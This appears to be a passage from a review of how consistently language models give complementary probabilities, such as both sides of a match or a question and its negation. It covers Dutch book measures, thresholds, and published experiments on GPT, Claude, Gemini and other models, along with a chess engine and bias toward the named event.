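Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if V is 0.01 or more. They say they had to pick some threshold, and they matched it to a forecaster whose probabilities of a Republican win and a Democratic win in a US presidential election add up to 110%. They allow some inconsistency because no real forecaster gives exactly the same answer every time. An election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next can still be useful.

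The threshold is lenient near 50% and strict near the extremes. The answers 0.50 and 0.59 have a V of about 0.008 and pass, though a bettor could still make 0.045 per unit staked, while 0.99 and 0.04 fail with an excess of only three points. No pair passes with an excess or shortfall of ten points or more. This follows from an inequality in *On the Renyi Divergence*, which for complementary questions becomes V ≥ −log(1 − d²), where d is the excess or shortfall. At d = 0.10 the right-hand side is 0.01005, which is already above the threshold. The frequentist threshold of 0.129 gives nearly the same cutoff around 50%, because v² is about twice V when the excess is small. The two tests can disagree near certainty, where the pair (1.00, 0.01) fails on V but passes the frequentist test.

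A threshold applied to one pair at a time can hide a systematic error. Suppose a model's two answers sum to 105% for every close match. The model passes every check, yet it overrates whichever player the question names by 2.5 points on average. All the measures above drop the sign of the excess, so they cannot distinguish this model from one whose sums are 105% half the time and 95% the other half. The average of d itself does distinguish them, so a tester should report it alongside any profit.

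Dropping the sign also prevents random variation from canceling out. If each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 points around coherent values, the average excess is zero, but the average linear profit is about 0.011. Averaging repeated answers to the same question before computing the profit reduces the part caused by random variation. Andrews and Sarkar point out that their measure is convex, so the profit against averaged answers is never higher than the average of the separate profits.

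### Three outcomes and many contestants

If a football match can end in a draw and the model gives only each team's probability of winning, a bettor can guarantee a profit when the two answers sum to more than 1, but not when they sum to less. If they sum to 1.05, selling half a ticket on each team guarantees a profit of 0.025, and the bettor keeps the whole 0.525 in a draw. If they sum to 0.95, a bettor who buys both tickets loses the full 0.95 in a draw.

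Adding a question about the draw restores the equality. Suppose that the model gives A 45%, B 27% and, in a third session, the draw 34%, for a total of 106%. Selling a third of a ticket on each result earns 0.06 / 3 = 0.02. For the market-maker measure, the bettor equalises the profit across the three results by shifting the log-odds of every price by the same amount until the prices sum to one. The repaired probabilities are about 42.8%, 25.2% and 32.0%, and the guaranteed profit is about 0.003. This is well under the 0.01 threshold, so a six-point excess over three results passes.

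*Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) states the general principle behind such repairs. As with capped stakes, the largest profit a trader can guarantee equals a distance from coherence, in this case a divergence between the market maker's current prices and the nearest coherent ones. The trader earns this profit by moving the market to those coherent prices. The type of divergence depends on the market maker's pricing rule.

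In a large field, dividing by the number of tickets can make the linear measure tiny. The informed forecaster in the conclave example gave 100 cardinals probabilities that summed to 0.975. A bettor who buys a hundredth of a ticket on each cardinal makes 0.00025, although buying one whole ticket on each would cost 0.975 and return 1. When the sum is too high, the bettor can do better by leaving contestants out. Suppose three favourites have 50%, 40% and 30%, and twenty outsiders have 0.5% each, for a total of 130%. Selling equal amounts of all 23 tickets makes 0.30 / 23, or about 0.013 per unit staked. Selling only the favourites makes 0.20 / 3, or about 0.067, because the outsiders' tickets use up the stake and bring in almost nothing. The linear program finds the better choice. It also handles events with more than one winner, such as reaching a World Cup semi-final, where one ticket on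 every team pays out four.

The program has to consider every joint outcome. Ten separate tennis matches have 1,024, and forty have about a trillion. Dragonevskiy notes that checking coherence is NP-complete for claims with arbitrary logical connections, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it. Dragonevskiy therefore limits the bettor to a few related claims at a time. A side swap needs only two, so it takes about the least computation of any available check, but a model can pass it on every pair and still give incoherent answers about combinations of matches.

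### Why a bookmaker's odds sum to more than one

Bookmakers also quote odds whose implied probabilities sum to more than one, without exposing themselves to a Dutch book. Decimal odds are the multiple of the stake that a winning bet returns, so the implied probability is one divided by the odds. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) gives the example of odds of 3 and 1.4 on the only two outcomes of an event. The implied probabilities are about 0.33 and 0.71, and their unrounded sum is about 1.05. The excess over one is the bookmaker's margin, or overround.

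A customer can't profit from a sum above one, because that would require selling tickets on every outcome to the bookmaker, who doesn't buy them. *Evaluating betting odds and free coupons using desirability* (Nakharutai, Caiado and Troffaes, 2019) shows that a bookmaker who quotes odds on every possible outcome avoids a sure loss if and only if the implied probabilities sum to at least one. In the paper's football example, odds of 3/4, 13/5 and 16/5 on a win, a draw and a loss imply probabilities that sum to 1.087. Buying a ticket on every outcome therefore costs 1.087 and returns 1.

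The margin can work as a Dutch book against the customers as a group. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) cites the view that a bookmaker aims for the same profit whatever the result. Suppose a bookmaker sells tickets on the tennis final at the model's prices, and customers spend 60 on A and 55 on B. This buys them 100 tickets on each player, so the bookmaker takes in 115, pays out 100 and keeps 15 whoever wins.

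A model's answers of 60% and 55% would therefore be safe as selling prices. But the prompt asks for a probability, which serves as a price for both buying and selling, so the test requires the sum to equal one. A forecaster who wanted to express doubt could quote separate buying and selling prices. Dragonevskiy restates a result by the statistician Peter Walley that a set of price ranges avoids a sure loss if and only if some coherent forecast lies inside all the ranges. For example, a forecaster who buys tickets on A at 0.45 and sells them at 0.60, and who buys tickets on B at 0.40 and sells them at 0.55, is safe because 0.525 and 0.475 fall within those ranges and sum to one. Explaining a model's excess as a margin of this kind requires evidence that its answers were selling prices. The explanation cannot cover shortfalls, because selling prices that sum to 0.90 lose money for certain.

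### A model that never agreed to bet

All these measures are open to the objection that the model has no money and never offered to trade. Andrews and Sarkar accept this and describe their profits as measures of incoherence, not financial returns. The distance form expresses the same incoherence without referring to bets. If a bettor could make 0.075 per unit staked, then equivalently, at least one of the two answers must change by 0.075 or more before they can agree with any distribution.

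According to the Dutch book argument, incoherence is irrational because a forecaster with incoherent probabilities would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Philosophers have disputed this since Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in 1926. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that an incoherent person may never suffer the loss, since they can refuse to bet or may never meet a clever bettor. Alan Hájek adds that the same prices allow a sure gain if someone takes the other side of every bet. For example, anyone who buys both tennis tickets from the model for a total of 1.15 gives it a certain profit of 0.15. It is not clear why the possible loss should count against incoherence if the possible gain does not count in its favour.

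The usual reply is that the bets only illustrate an inconsistency that exists without them. Ramsey wrote that an incoherent person's choices would depend on the form in which the options were offered. In the tennis example, buying a ticket on A has the same payoff as selling a ticket on B and setting aside 1 to cover it. That payoff is worth 0.60 according to the model's answer about A, but 0.45 according to its answer about B. The philosopher Brad Armendt calls such conflicting evaluations of the same option "divided-mind" inconsistency, and considers them a flaw of rationality whether or not anyone bets.

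This reply assumes that several bets together are worth the sum of their separate values, a premise that *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) lists as the Package Principle. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a person with four dollars who needs two for the bus, and who might happily risk two dollars on either of two bets but refuse to take both. The principle is more plausible for small stakes, and a model that states probabilities has no other use for the money. The encyclopedia concludes that, under idealised assumptions linking beliefs to the valuation of bets, the argument shows incoherence to be a defect in how someone evaluates options, but not that merely having incoherent beliefs is irrational. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) supports coherence without any bets, by proving that for every incoherent forecast some coherent one scores better in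 every possible outcome.

The Dutch book argument has a more specific weakness when applied to a side swap. Brian Hedden observed that it treats a person's probability for an event as a fair price for bets both on and against it, which already assumes that the probability of "not H" is one minus the probability of H. When A and B are the only possible winners, the side swap tests almost exactly that assumption. The argument therefore adds little support for the claim that answers of 60% for A and 55% for B contain an error. They contain an error because, under the rules of the final, exactly one player wins, so A's chance cannot be both 60% and 45%.

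## What models answer when asked both ways

None of the experiments in this section tested side-swapping directly, by asking a language model about each side of real matches or elections in separate sessions and publishing the sums of the probabilities. Some asked about an event and its negation in separate sessions, without naming the other side. Others used real contests but asked for all the outcomes in one reply. One swapped the two sides in chess, but tested a chess engine instead of a language model.

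Football benchmarks could supply the missing data if they asked about the two teams separately. In *WorldCupArena*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) had 13 systems forecast the 2026 World Cup. Each reply gave the home, draw and away probabilities together, along with the score, the scorers and the match statistics. For the tournament as a whole, software worked out the group tables from each model's predicted scores, and the model then forecast the resulting knockout bracket. A model therefore could not predict that a team would reach the semi-finals if its predicted scores had already eliminated that team in the groups.

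*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this on real contests. Its benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes its questions from the exchange Kalshi, and 76% of its 1,367 events are sports. In one experiment on 100 events, five models gave the probability that each question would resolve yes and the probability that it would resolve no. The researchers then averaged the first number with one minus the second. This average is the symmetrised forecast m, except that the second question negates the first instead of asking about the other contestant. They published the Brier score and calibration error of the averages, but not the sums of the two probabilities.

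Those scores are not enough to recover the sums. For any pair of answers, the squared error of the average equals the mean of the two squared errors minus d²/4. The average d² could therefore be calculated from the Brier scores of the yes forecasts, the no forecasts and the averages, but the published results don't include the score for the no forecasts.

### Questions and their negations

Fluri and colleagues tested two OpenAI models in 2023, both now several generations old. They took 175 questions from Autocast, a dataset of forecasting questions, and paired each with its negation. To avoid leaked answers, they dropped every question that would resolve before 2025. They measured the size of the excess, |p + n − 1|, where p and n are the answers to the original and negated questions, and called a violation strong if it was above 0.2.

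The table gives their results at temperature zero for negation and three other checks. The paraphrasing check compares answers to several wordings of one question. The monotonicity check compares forecasts of a quantity in successive years, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which cannot get slower. Bayes' rule requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A).

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, mean violation | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, mean violation | GPT-4, strong violations |
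|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.34 | 52.6% | 0.10 | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.21 | 30.8% | 0.13 | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 0.23 | 42.0% | 0.11 | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 0.28 | 68.6% | 0.25 | 58.8% |

The scores can be compared between models but not between checks, because each check has its own formula. For example, the formula for Bayes' rule takes a square root, so a score of 0.25 on that check means a gap of only about 0.06 between the two products.

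GPT-3.5-turbo did badly on negation. Its probabilities for a question and its negation missed a sum of one by 0.34 on average, no better than the 0.33 expected from two independent random numbers between 0 and 1. It stayed within 0.2 more often than random numbers would (47% of the time, against 36%), but for the overall average to be 0.34, its other misses must have averaged more than 0.45. A model misses by about that much when it answers 25% to both a question and its negation.

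GPT-4 cut the mean violation by more than two thirds, a larger improvement than on any other check. A model that answers 50% to every question has no negation violations, so this improvement doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 is a better forecaster.

Random variation between replies explains little of this. Fluri and colleagues repeated the paraphrasing test, asking the identical question four times, and found that randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. They did not run this control on the negated pairs, but randomness was probably a minor factor there too, because the same two models answered them and the researchers took the median of several replies in every test.

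The GPT-4 figures also allow a rough estimate of what a side swap might have shown. The excess in a side swap is the error on the negation plus the error on rewording "A fails to win" as "B wins". If contest questions had behaved like these, the negation error would have averaged 0.10 in size and the rewording error at most 0.13, since the paraphrasing score is the largest gap between any two wordings. The excess would then have averaged at most 0.23 in size, and less if the two errors sometimes cancelled. However, the rewording error could well have been larger, because "B wins" introduces a different name with different associations, which an ordinary paraphrase does not.

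Fluri and colleagues asked one-sentence questions, which a model might read differently in the two sessions, so part of the measured violation may come from the wording. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues used fuller questions, each with a title, detailed resolution criteria and a date. One set came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. For another, they had a model write questions from news articles and checked the answers with a search tool, which left 2,621 questions with an error rate below 5%. All the events happened after the tested models' training data ended.

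Questions written from news reports mostly resolve yes, because the reports describe things that happened. To balance the outcomes, the researchers had a model change key names and details in the questions while keeping the theme. For a match report, this could turn "Will A win?" into "Will B win?", which is a side swap. But the researchers did not pair the altered questions with the originals.

For the negation check, GPT-4o wrote the opposite of each question, with criteria to match. After the verification described earlier, each forecaster answered 200 pairs from the forecasting sites and 300 from the news, with each question in a separate query. The other nine checks also used 500 sets of questions each, for 5,000 in total. The forecasters were built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini and three sizes of Llama 3.1. The exception was o1-preview, which answered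 only 50 sets per check because of its cost.

This procedure would need few changes for a side swap. The model that writes the second question would replace A with B instead of negating the sentence. The verifying model would check for any result that makes both questions resolve the same way, and would need the rules of the competition to do so.

### Chess positions with the sides exchanged

Fluri and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and does not process language. For each position, it returns a number between −1 (the player to move will lose) and 1 (that player will win), with 0 for a draw. The researchers swapped White's and Black's arrangements of pieces, as described earlier, which should leave the evaluation unchanged.

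They did this for 400,000 positions from a database of real games. The evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of them (about 1,600 positions), by more than 0.1 in 0.07%, and by more than 0.25 in 0.01% (about 40 positions). It never changed by more than 0.75.

Leela's evaluation scale is two units wide, so a change of 0.05 equals 2.5 percentage points of expected score, counting a draw as half a win. The language model test set the threshold for a strong violation at 20 points, which equals a change of 0.4 on Leela's scale. By that standard, at most about one position in 10,000 failed, compared with one negated pair in nine for GPT-4. Leela ran in a deterministic mode, so none of the differences came from random variation.

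The engine was much less consistent across forced moves than across an exchange of sides. When a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot affect who is winning. Yet the engine's evaluations before and after such a move differed by more than 0.05 in 6.3% of 400,000 positions, about 16 times as often as after an exchange of sides. A system can therefore treat the two sides almost identically and still give inconsistent evaluations of the same game.

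Rare failures can also be more common than a random sample suggests. In a related test, Fluri and colleagues rotated or reflected boards without pawns, which should not change the engine's evaluation either. The evaluation changed by more than 0.5 in 0.05% of randomly generated positions. That share rose to between 0.2% and 0.5% when they used a genetic algorithm to search for failures by repeatedly altering the positions with the most inconsistent evaluations. They did not run such a search on positions with the sides exchanged.

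These results are hard to apply to forecasts of real contests. White and Black have no reputations, but a language model asked about two tennis players recognizes their names, and its training data probably contains much more about one than the other.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on questions about stock returns. Some of the questions form complementary pairs, although a stock return is not a contest between opponents. The models answered each question in a separate session.

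The researchers drew 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, for a total of 100 stock-days. The prompt listed the stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. It divided the next day's return into four ranges: more than one standard deviation below zero, up to one below, up to one above, and more than one above. The model gave the probability that the return would fall in a particular range or combination of ranges. Choosing one, two or three of the four ranges gives 14 possible events, which form seven complementary pairs.

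For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average guaranteed profit was 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. For Mistral Small 3.2, the average was 0.1994, almost a hundred times as much. The other 13 models fell in between. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 were statistically distinguishable.

These profits limit how far the sum of any complementary pair can be from one. A bettor facing all 14 prices can always bet on a single pair and earn half its distance from one, so that distance can be at most twice the profit on the whole panel. On an average stock-day, the worst pair was therefore off by at most 0.4 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 40 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Mistral's pairs may have been off by less, because the profit could also have come from other inconsistencies, such as a wide range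 priced differently from the sum of the two narrow ranges that make it up.

GPT-OSS-120B is not a typical case. Andrews and Sarkar chose it for their more detailed experiments partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials and partly because it was released before the test period. It also gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time.

Even this model became less coherent when the prompt was more like an ordinary forecasting question. Its incoherence rose slightly when the prompt named the company, and substantially when it also included a news headline about the company. Asking about a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead raised the average profit to between 0.007 and 0.008, nearly four times the baseline. Those prompts also told the model to assume the company would still be listed, so the distance in time may not be the only cause.

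Questions about two stocks, labelled A and B, also made the forecasts less coherent. The model gave probabilities for each stock's return and for combinations, such as both stocks falling sharply on the same day. Adding the combinations raised the average profit by 0.0024, which is more than the baseline itself. This is the closest the experiment came to a contest, but none of the questions asked which stock would do better. Asking "Will A's return be higher than B's?" and then asking again with the names exchanged would have made a side swap, apart from the tiny chance of a tie.

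In the most striking part of the study, the researchers added a short personal note from the person requesting the forecast. They tried seven notes on GPT-OSS-120B:

- The person had coffee that morning.
- The person has invested about 10% of their savings in the company.
- The person is scared about what the stock might do.
- The person loves gambling and big risks.
- The person feels really optimistic.
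- The person's phone battery is at 70%.
- The person knows little about forecasting, but has a gut feeling that the probability is around 70%.

At least six of the seven notes, including the coffee note, increased incoherence significantly. The gut feeling and optimism notes had the largest effects, and the worst notes increased incoherence about tenfold.

If a note contains real information, such as a good reason for an investor's optimism, it should change the model's answers without making them incoherent. Evidence that the stock will rise should raise the probability of a rise and lower the probability of a fall by the same amount.

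A number such as 70% could easily cause incoherence if it pulls every answer towards itself. Suppose a model would give A 60% and B 40%, and mentioning 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way there. The answers become 61% and 43%, totalling 104%. A tenfold increase from the baseline would bring the profit to about 0.02, which for a single pair is also an excess of four points. The experiment does not establish that the notes worked in this way, but it does show that a tester should keep both prompts free of stray remarks, and that two users who chat with the model before asking may receive less compatible answers than a clean test suggests.

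### All the outcomes in one reply

The main Prophet Arena results look very different. Yang and colleagues gave each model a Kalshi event, such as who would win the basketball championship, and a list of possible outcomes. The model returned a probability for every outcome in a single reply. The prompt also included summaries of recent news and the latest market price of each outcome.

To measure coherence, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash identify the events in which exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. For each of these events, a model scored 1 if its probabilities summed to one, within an unstated tolerance, and 0 otherwise. The average scores of 21 model versions ranged from 0.993 to 0.996, which means the sums were wrong in four to seven events per thousand.

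The models achieved this without an instruction to make the probabilities sum to one. The standard prompt required only that each number lie between 0 and 1. But the market prices in the prompt already summed to roughly one, so a model that stayed close to them would have scored well without checking its total.

The scores are so similar that they hardly distinguish the models. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored 0.994, and the much stronger GPT-5 scored 0.995 at its highest reasoning effort. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, even though its Brier score of 0.303 was worse than answering 50% every time. The failure rates may be so similar because most models failed on the same few events. For instance, if Gemini mistakenly marked a list of five candidates as complete when a sixth could still win, a coherent model would leave some probability for the sixth and be marked wrong.

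A second test on the same forecasts showed larger differences between the models. Some Kalshi events contain a series of thresholds, such as whether the price of bitcoin will be above $200,000 and whether it will be above $220,000. The probability for the higher threshold can't exceed the probability for the lower one. GPT-5 ordered 99.9% of neighbouring thresholds correctly at its highest reasoning effort, while Grok-3-Mini ordered 90.1% correctly, even though 99.4% of its sums were correct. Making probabilities add up to one seems an especially easy form of coherence when the model can see the whole list.

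Schröder and colleagues found similar results for football. Their seven models made 8,736 forecasts of World Cup matches, and the software never had to rescale the probabilities. In this case the prompt required the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win to sum to one, and the two teams' chances of advancing to sum to one as well.

Although no replies were rescaled, some first replies may have had wrong sums. The software requested 206 repairs of invalid replies, 114 of them from Mistral Large and none from GPT-5.5. The published counts do not separate wrong sums from other faults, such as a missing field. Almost 98% of first replies passed every check, including the sums.

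The replies also contained many apparent contradictions that were not errors. Each model gave the most likely score as well as the probability of each result. Without web search, the score implied a different result from the most probable one in roughly a third of forecasts. For example, a model might predict a score of 1–1 while rating a home win the most likely result. This can be coherent, because a 45% chance of a home win might be spread over scores such as 1–0, 2–0 and 2–1, each less likely than 1–1.

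The same models had more trouble with the semi-finals. Before the tournament, they gave each of the 48 teams a probability of reaching the last four, and these probabilities must sum to four. Each of the seven models answered with and without web search and under two styles of prompt, which produced 28 sets of answers. Several did not sum to four, and the size of the error depended strongly on the model.

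The prompt made clear that there were four places by asking for exactly four final picks, and on average 3.29 of the picks were right. But it didn't specify that the probabilities had to sum to four, whereas the prompts for questions with one correct team specified that they had to sum to one. The list was also much longer than the three outcomes of a match, and four is a less familiar total than one. The experiment changed all of these things at once, so it can't show which mattered, but it does show that probabilities given in a single reply are not always coherent.

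### Why the results disagree

The table gives the main results as percentage points of error in the sum wherever the published figures allow it. For Andrews and Sarkar, it gives the upper limit for the worst complementary pair on an average stock-day.

| Experiment | How the model answered | Error in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Fluri and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo | separate sessions | 34 points on average |
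| Fluri and colleagues, GPT-4 | separate sessions | 10 points on average |
| Andrews and Sarkar, Mistral Small 3.2 | separate sessions | at most 40 points |
| Andrews and Sarkar, GPT-OSS-120B | separate sessions | at most 0.4 points |
| Yang and colleagues, 21 model versions | one reply | outside the tolerance in 0.4% to 0.7% of events |
| Schröder and colleagues, matches | one reply, total stated | no forecast needed rescaling |
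| Schröder and colleagues, semi-finals | one reply, total not stated | several of 28 sets missed |

The method of asking probably explains most of the difference between the large errors and the near-perfect scores. Andrews and Sarkar tried both methods with the same model and the same events, and GPT-OSS-120B's small incoherence almost vanished when all 14 events appeared in one query. When the whole list is in one query, a model can adjust the last number to fit the others. In separate sessions, it has to produce compatible answers without access to its earlier ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that most models handle mutually exclusive outcomes reliably. This is true within a single reply, but it doesn't mean that two users asking about opposite sides will get compatible answers.

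Newer models do better in some of these comparisons, but a recent release doesn't guarantee coherence. GPT-4 was far more coherent than GPT-3.5-turbo on negations, but the hundredfold range that Andrews and Sarkar found was among models all in use in 2026 and given identical prompts. When models forecast all the outcomes in one reply, their age and ability make almost no visible difference to the sums.

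Whether a pair of answers counts as a failure depends on the threshold. The tennis example's excess of 15 points is not a strong violation for Fluri and colleagues, whose limit is 20 points, but it fails the test of Paleka and colleagues, whose limit is at most 10. GPT-4's average error was 10 points, and 10.9% of its errors were above 20 points. A bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 12.5 points would produce almost exactly these figures. If GPT-4's errors did follow that curve, about 42% of them would be above 10 points, so the same answers would have a failure rate of 11% with a 20-point limit and 42% with a 10-point limit. Failure rates from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the thresholds match.

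GPT-4's 10 points and GPT-OSS-120B's 0.4 are both averages, and both models answered in separate sessions, so neither the threshold nor the method of asking can explain the gap. The newer model may be more coherent, but the questions were also very different. The stock prompt supplied 60 past returns, and a model that counts how many fell in each range will get matching frequencies in every session. A question about an election or a tennis final gives the model nothing to count, so it has to estimate from whatever it recalls and finds relevant in that session. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt included a company's name, a headline or a personal remark, which suggests that it would be less coherent on real contests than it was on anonymous returns.

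A small experiment could settle much of this. The 2026 World Cup had 32 knockout matches, each of which had to produce a winner. A researcher could ask several models "Will A win the tie?" and "Will B win the tie?" in separate sessions, then ask for both probabilities in one reply. For each method, the researcher would report the average signed excess over 100%, because absolute errors don't show whether the totals tend to be too high or too low. Questions for a current model would have to be about future matches. If the excess varied from match to match as much as GPT-4's errors on negations did, the average over 32 matches would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is small enough to detect an average excess of five points. Detecting an average excess of one point would take more than 600 matches, which a season of professional tennis would supply.

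## Why the two answers differ

If a model gives A a 60% chance of winning and B a 55% chance, the answers are inconsistent because they add up to more than 100%, but the sum alone doesn't show which of four likely causes is responsible. The model may overrate or underrate whatever event the question names. It may favour the contestant named first. Its answers may vary at random between runs. If it can search the web, it may also find different evidence in the two sessions.

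An example with invented numbers shows how the effects of the named event and the order of the names combine. Suppose a model's underlying probability that A will win is 0.50. A bias towards A, perhaps because A is famous, moves 0.04 from B's chance to A's. The model also adds 0.03 to whichever event the question names and 0.02 to the chance of the contestant named first. The forecast for "Will A beat B?" is then 0.50 + 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.59, and the forecast for "Will B beat A?" is 0.50 − 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.51. The two forecasts sum to 1.10, an excess of 0.10.

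If the tester keeps A first in both prompts, asking "A plays B. Will A win?" and "A plays B. Will B win?", the answer about A is still 0.59. In the question about B, the order now helps A, so the answer is 0.50 − 0.04 + 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.47. The excess falls by 0.04, which is twice the first-name effect. The remaining 0.06 is twice the tilt.

### Crossing side with order

A tester can measure both effects by asking about each side in each order.

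| Question | "A plays B." | "B plays A." |
|---|---|---|
| "Will A win?" | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| "Will B win?" | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Without any tilt, the four answers would sum to 2. They sum to 2.12, and the tilt is a quarter of the excess, or 0.03. Each contestant gets a probability 0.04 higher when named first than when named second, and the first-name effect is half of that, or 0.02.

Asking only "Will A beat B?" and "Will B beat A?" can hide both the tilt and the order effect. If the model favoured the second name by 0.03 instead of the first by 0.02, the two effects would cancel and the answers would be 0.54 and 0.46, which sum to one. Only the other two prompts would reveal the effects.

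The favouritism can't be detected from the four prompts because it raises A's answers by 0.04 and lowers B's by 0.04, so it cancels when an answer for A is added to one for B. Subtracting B's answers from one and then averaging all four gives A a probability of 0.54. A model that estimated 0.54 without favouring either player would give the same answers. To tell the two models apart, a tester needs other evidence, such as the results of many matches or a version of the question that hides the players' names.

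### A tilt toward the named event

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) provides the most extensive measurements of the tilt. It contains 60 short scenarios, ten in each of six areas such as business and health habits. In one, a student preparing for an exam has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar. The model is asked separately for the probability that the student passes and the probability that the student does not. No scenario has a known answer, and each is uncertain enough that any estimate between 20% and 80% would be reasonable. Sixteen models from eight providers answered each question five to ten times.

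The benchmark's score, called Skew, uses probabilities from 0 to 100:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

The excess d was positive for 14 models, ranging from +4.2 percentage points for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, with GPT-5.4 at +10.0. It was negative for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). GPT-OSS-120B scored +6.3, although it was off by at most 0.4 points on an average day in the stock experiment. The two experiments differ in many ways, but this result supports the suspicion that the model's coherence on anonymous returns would not carry over to ordinary questions.

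Skew does not measure optimism or pessimism, although Cho and Koshiyama describe positive values as optimism and negative values as pessimism. Suppose success and failure are equally likely. An optimistic model that answers 60% for success and 40% for failure has a Skew of zero, because the 10 extra points for success cancel the 10 missing from failure, just as favouritism toward A cancels. The paper opens with a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. That model's Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic even though its probability for success is almost five times its probability for failure.

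The paper's own breakdown of the scores supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.4-mini averaged about 57% for success and 56% for failure, which Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge is joint inflation rather than optimism about outcomes. They describe Sonnet 4.6, which averaged about 43% and 49%, as underestimating success while judging failure almost correctly. That holds only if the true success rate is 50%, but invented scenarios have no true rate. The scores do show that most models tilt toward the named event and two tilt against it. Under the additive model, the tilt is half the Skew, so GPT-5.4's tilt is about five points per answer.

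The tilt appears only when the model has to estimate the probability. On 15 control questions that stated the rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated the stated figure and the excess was zero. The tilt also varied much more between models than between prompt languages, with standard deviations of 7.2 and 1.5 points in a test of 17 models in six languages.

GPT-5.4's excess averaged 10 points but varied between scenarios, with a standard deviation of 7. Subtracting five points from each of its answers would therefore remove the average excess but leave many pairs with totals far from 100%.

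### What alignment training changes

To test whether the tilt comes from post-training, Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven base models with their chat versions on the same 60 scenarios. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer.

| Family | Pairs of models | Change in the excess from base to chat, in points |
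|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

The direction was the same for every pair within the Qwen and Llama families, which is good evidence that post-training affects the tilt. The paper concludes that post-training also sets the tilt's sign, but the sign changed in only six of the eleven pairs. It also describes Qwen's training as reducing the bias in all five pairs, although two ended further from zero. One of them, Qwen3-4B, went from an almost unbiased +0.4 to −15.5.

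Some of the comparisons rest on incomplete data, because the two larger Llama base models gave a readable answer only about 60% of the time and the Mistral base model 11% of the time. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the families differ because Llama's training rewarded helpfulness and Qwen's put more weight on truthfulness, but they present this as a hypothesis to test.

An older experiment found a strong tilt in the opposite direction from most of these chat models. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2 about events from an internal Google prediction market, then reworded each event as its opposite, for example from "Candidate A becomes president" to "Candidate A does not become president". The answers averaged 25% for the original events and 60% for the opposites. The sum is about 86% rather than the 100% expected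 of opposites, which implies a tilt of seven points against whatever the question described.

The model's tilt toward low probabilities made it look skilful. Most of the events did not happen, so low answers scored well, and PaLM 2's Brier score of 0.122 was better than the human market's 0.133. When Pratt and colleagues gave equal weight to events that happened and events that did not, the humans scored better. The tilt also depended on the prompt, since the model gave consistently higher probabilities when it had to write a rationale before answering.

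### A preference for "no", or against the event

A side question is a yes-or-no question, even when the model replies with a number. People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever a question asserts, an effect called acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is about 10% in humans and tests whether five language models share it.

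Braun used classification tasks on legal texts. The neutral version of a question offered two options, such as whether a clause is "valid" or "void", while the yes-or-no version asked "Is this clause valid?". A model with acquiescence bias would say yes more often than it chose "valid". In English, all five models did the opposite, giving answers equivalent to the second option, "void", 31% to 203% more often in the yes-or-no version. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

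Braun concludes that the models prefer the word "no", whatever it means in context. The main evidence comes from a further version of the question, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", where "no" means that the clause is valid. Four of the five models answered "no" to this question more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version.

In the "disagree" question, "no" corresponds to the first option, so the "no" answers should be compared with first-option choices in the neutral version. GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version, so a consistent model would have answered "no" to the "disagree" question 2,129 times, but GPT-4o did so only 1,476 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than consistency required. In both kinds of question, the models moved toward rejecting the option named, whether that meant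 answering "no" or "yes, I disagree". This looks more like a bias against the named option than a preference for the word "no". Braun's prompts also listed "Yes" before "No", so a preference for the answer listed first could have contributed to the "disagree" result.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these explanations with a crossed design. Ten recent models, in 23 configurations, judged moral dilemmas in 1.35 million calls. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action, and others asked whether it opposed it. Half of the prompts listed "yes" first and half listed "no" first. With this design, the mismatch between the approve and oppose answers splits exactly into a part due to the answer word and a part due to its position in the list.

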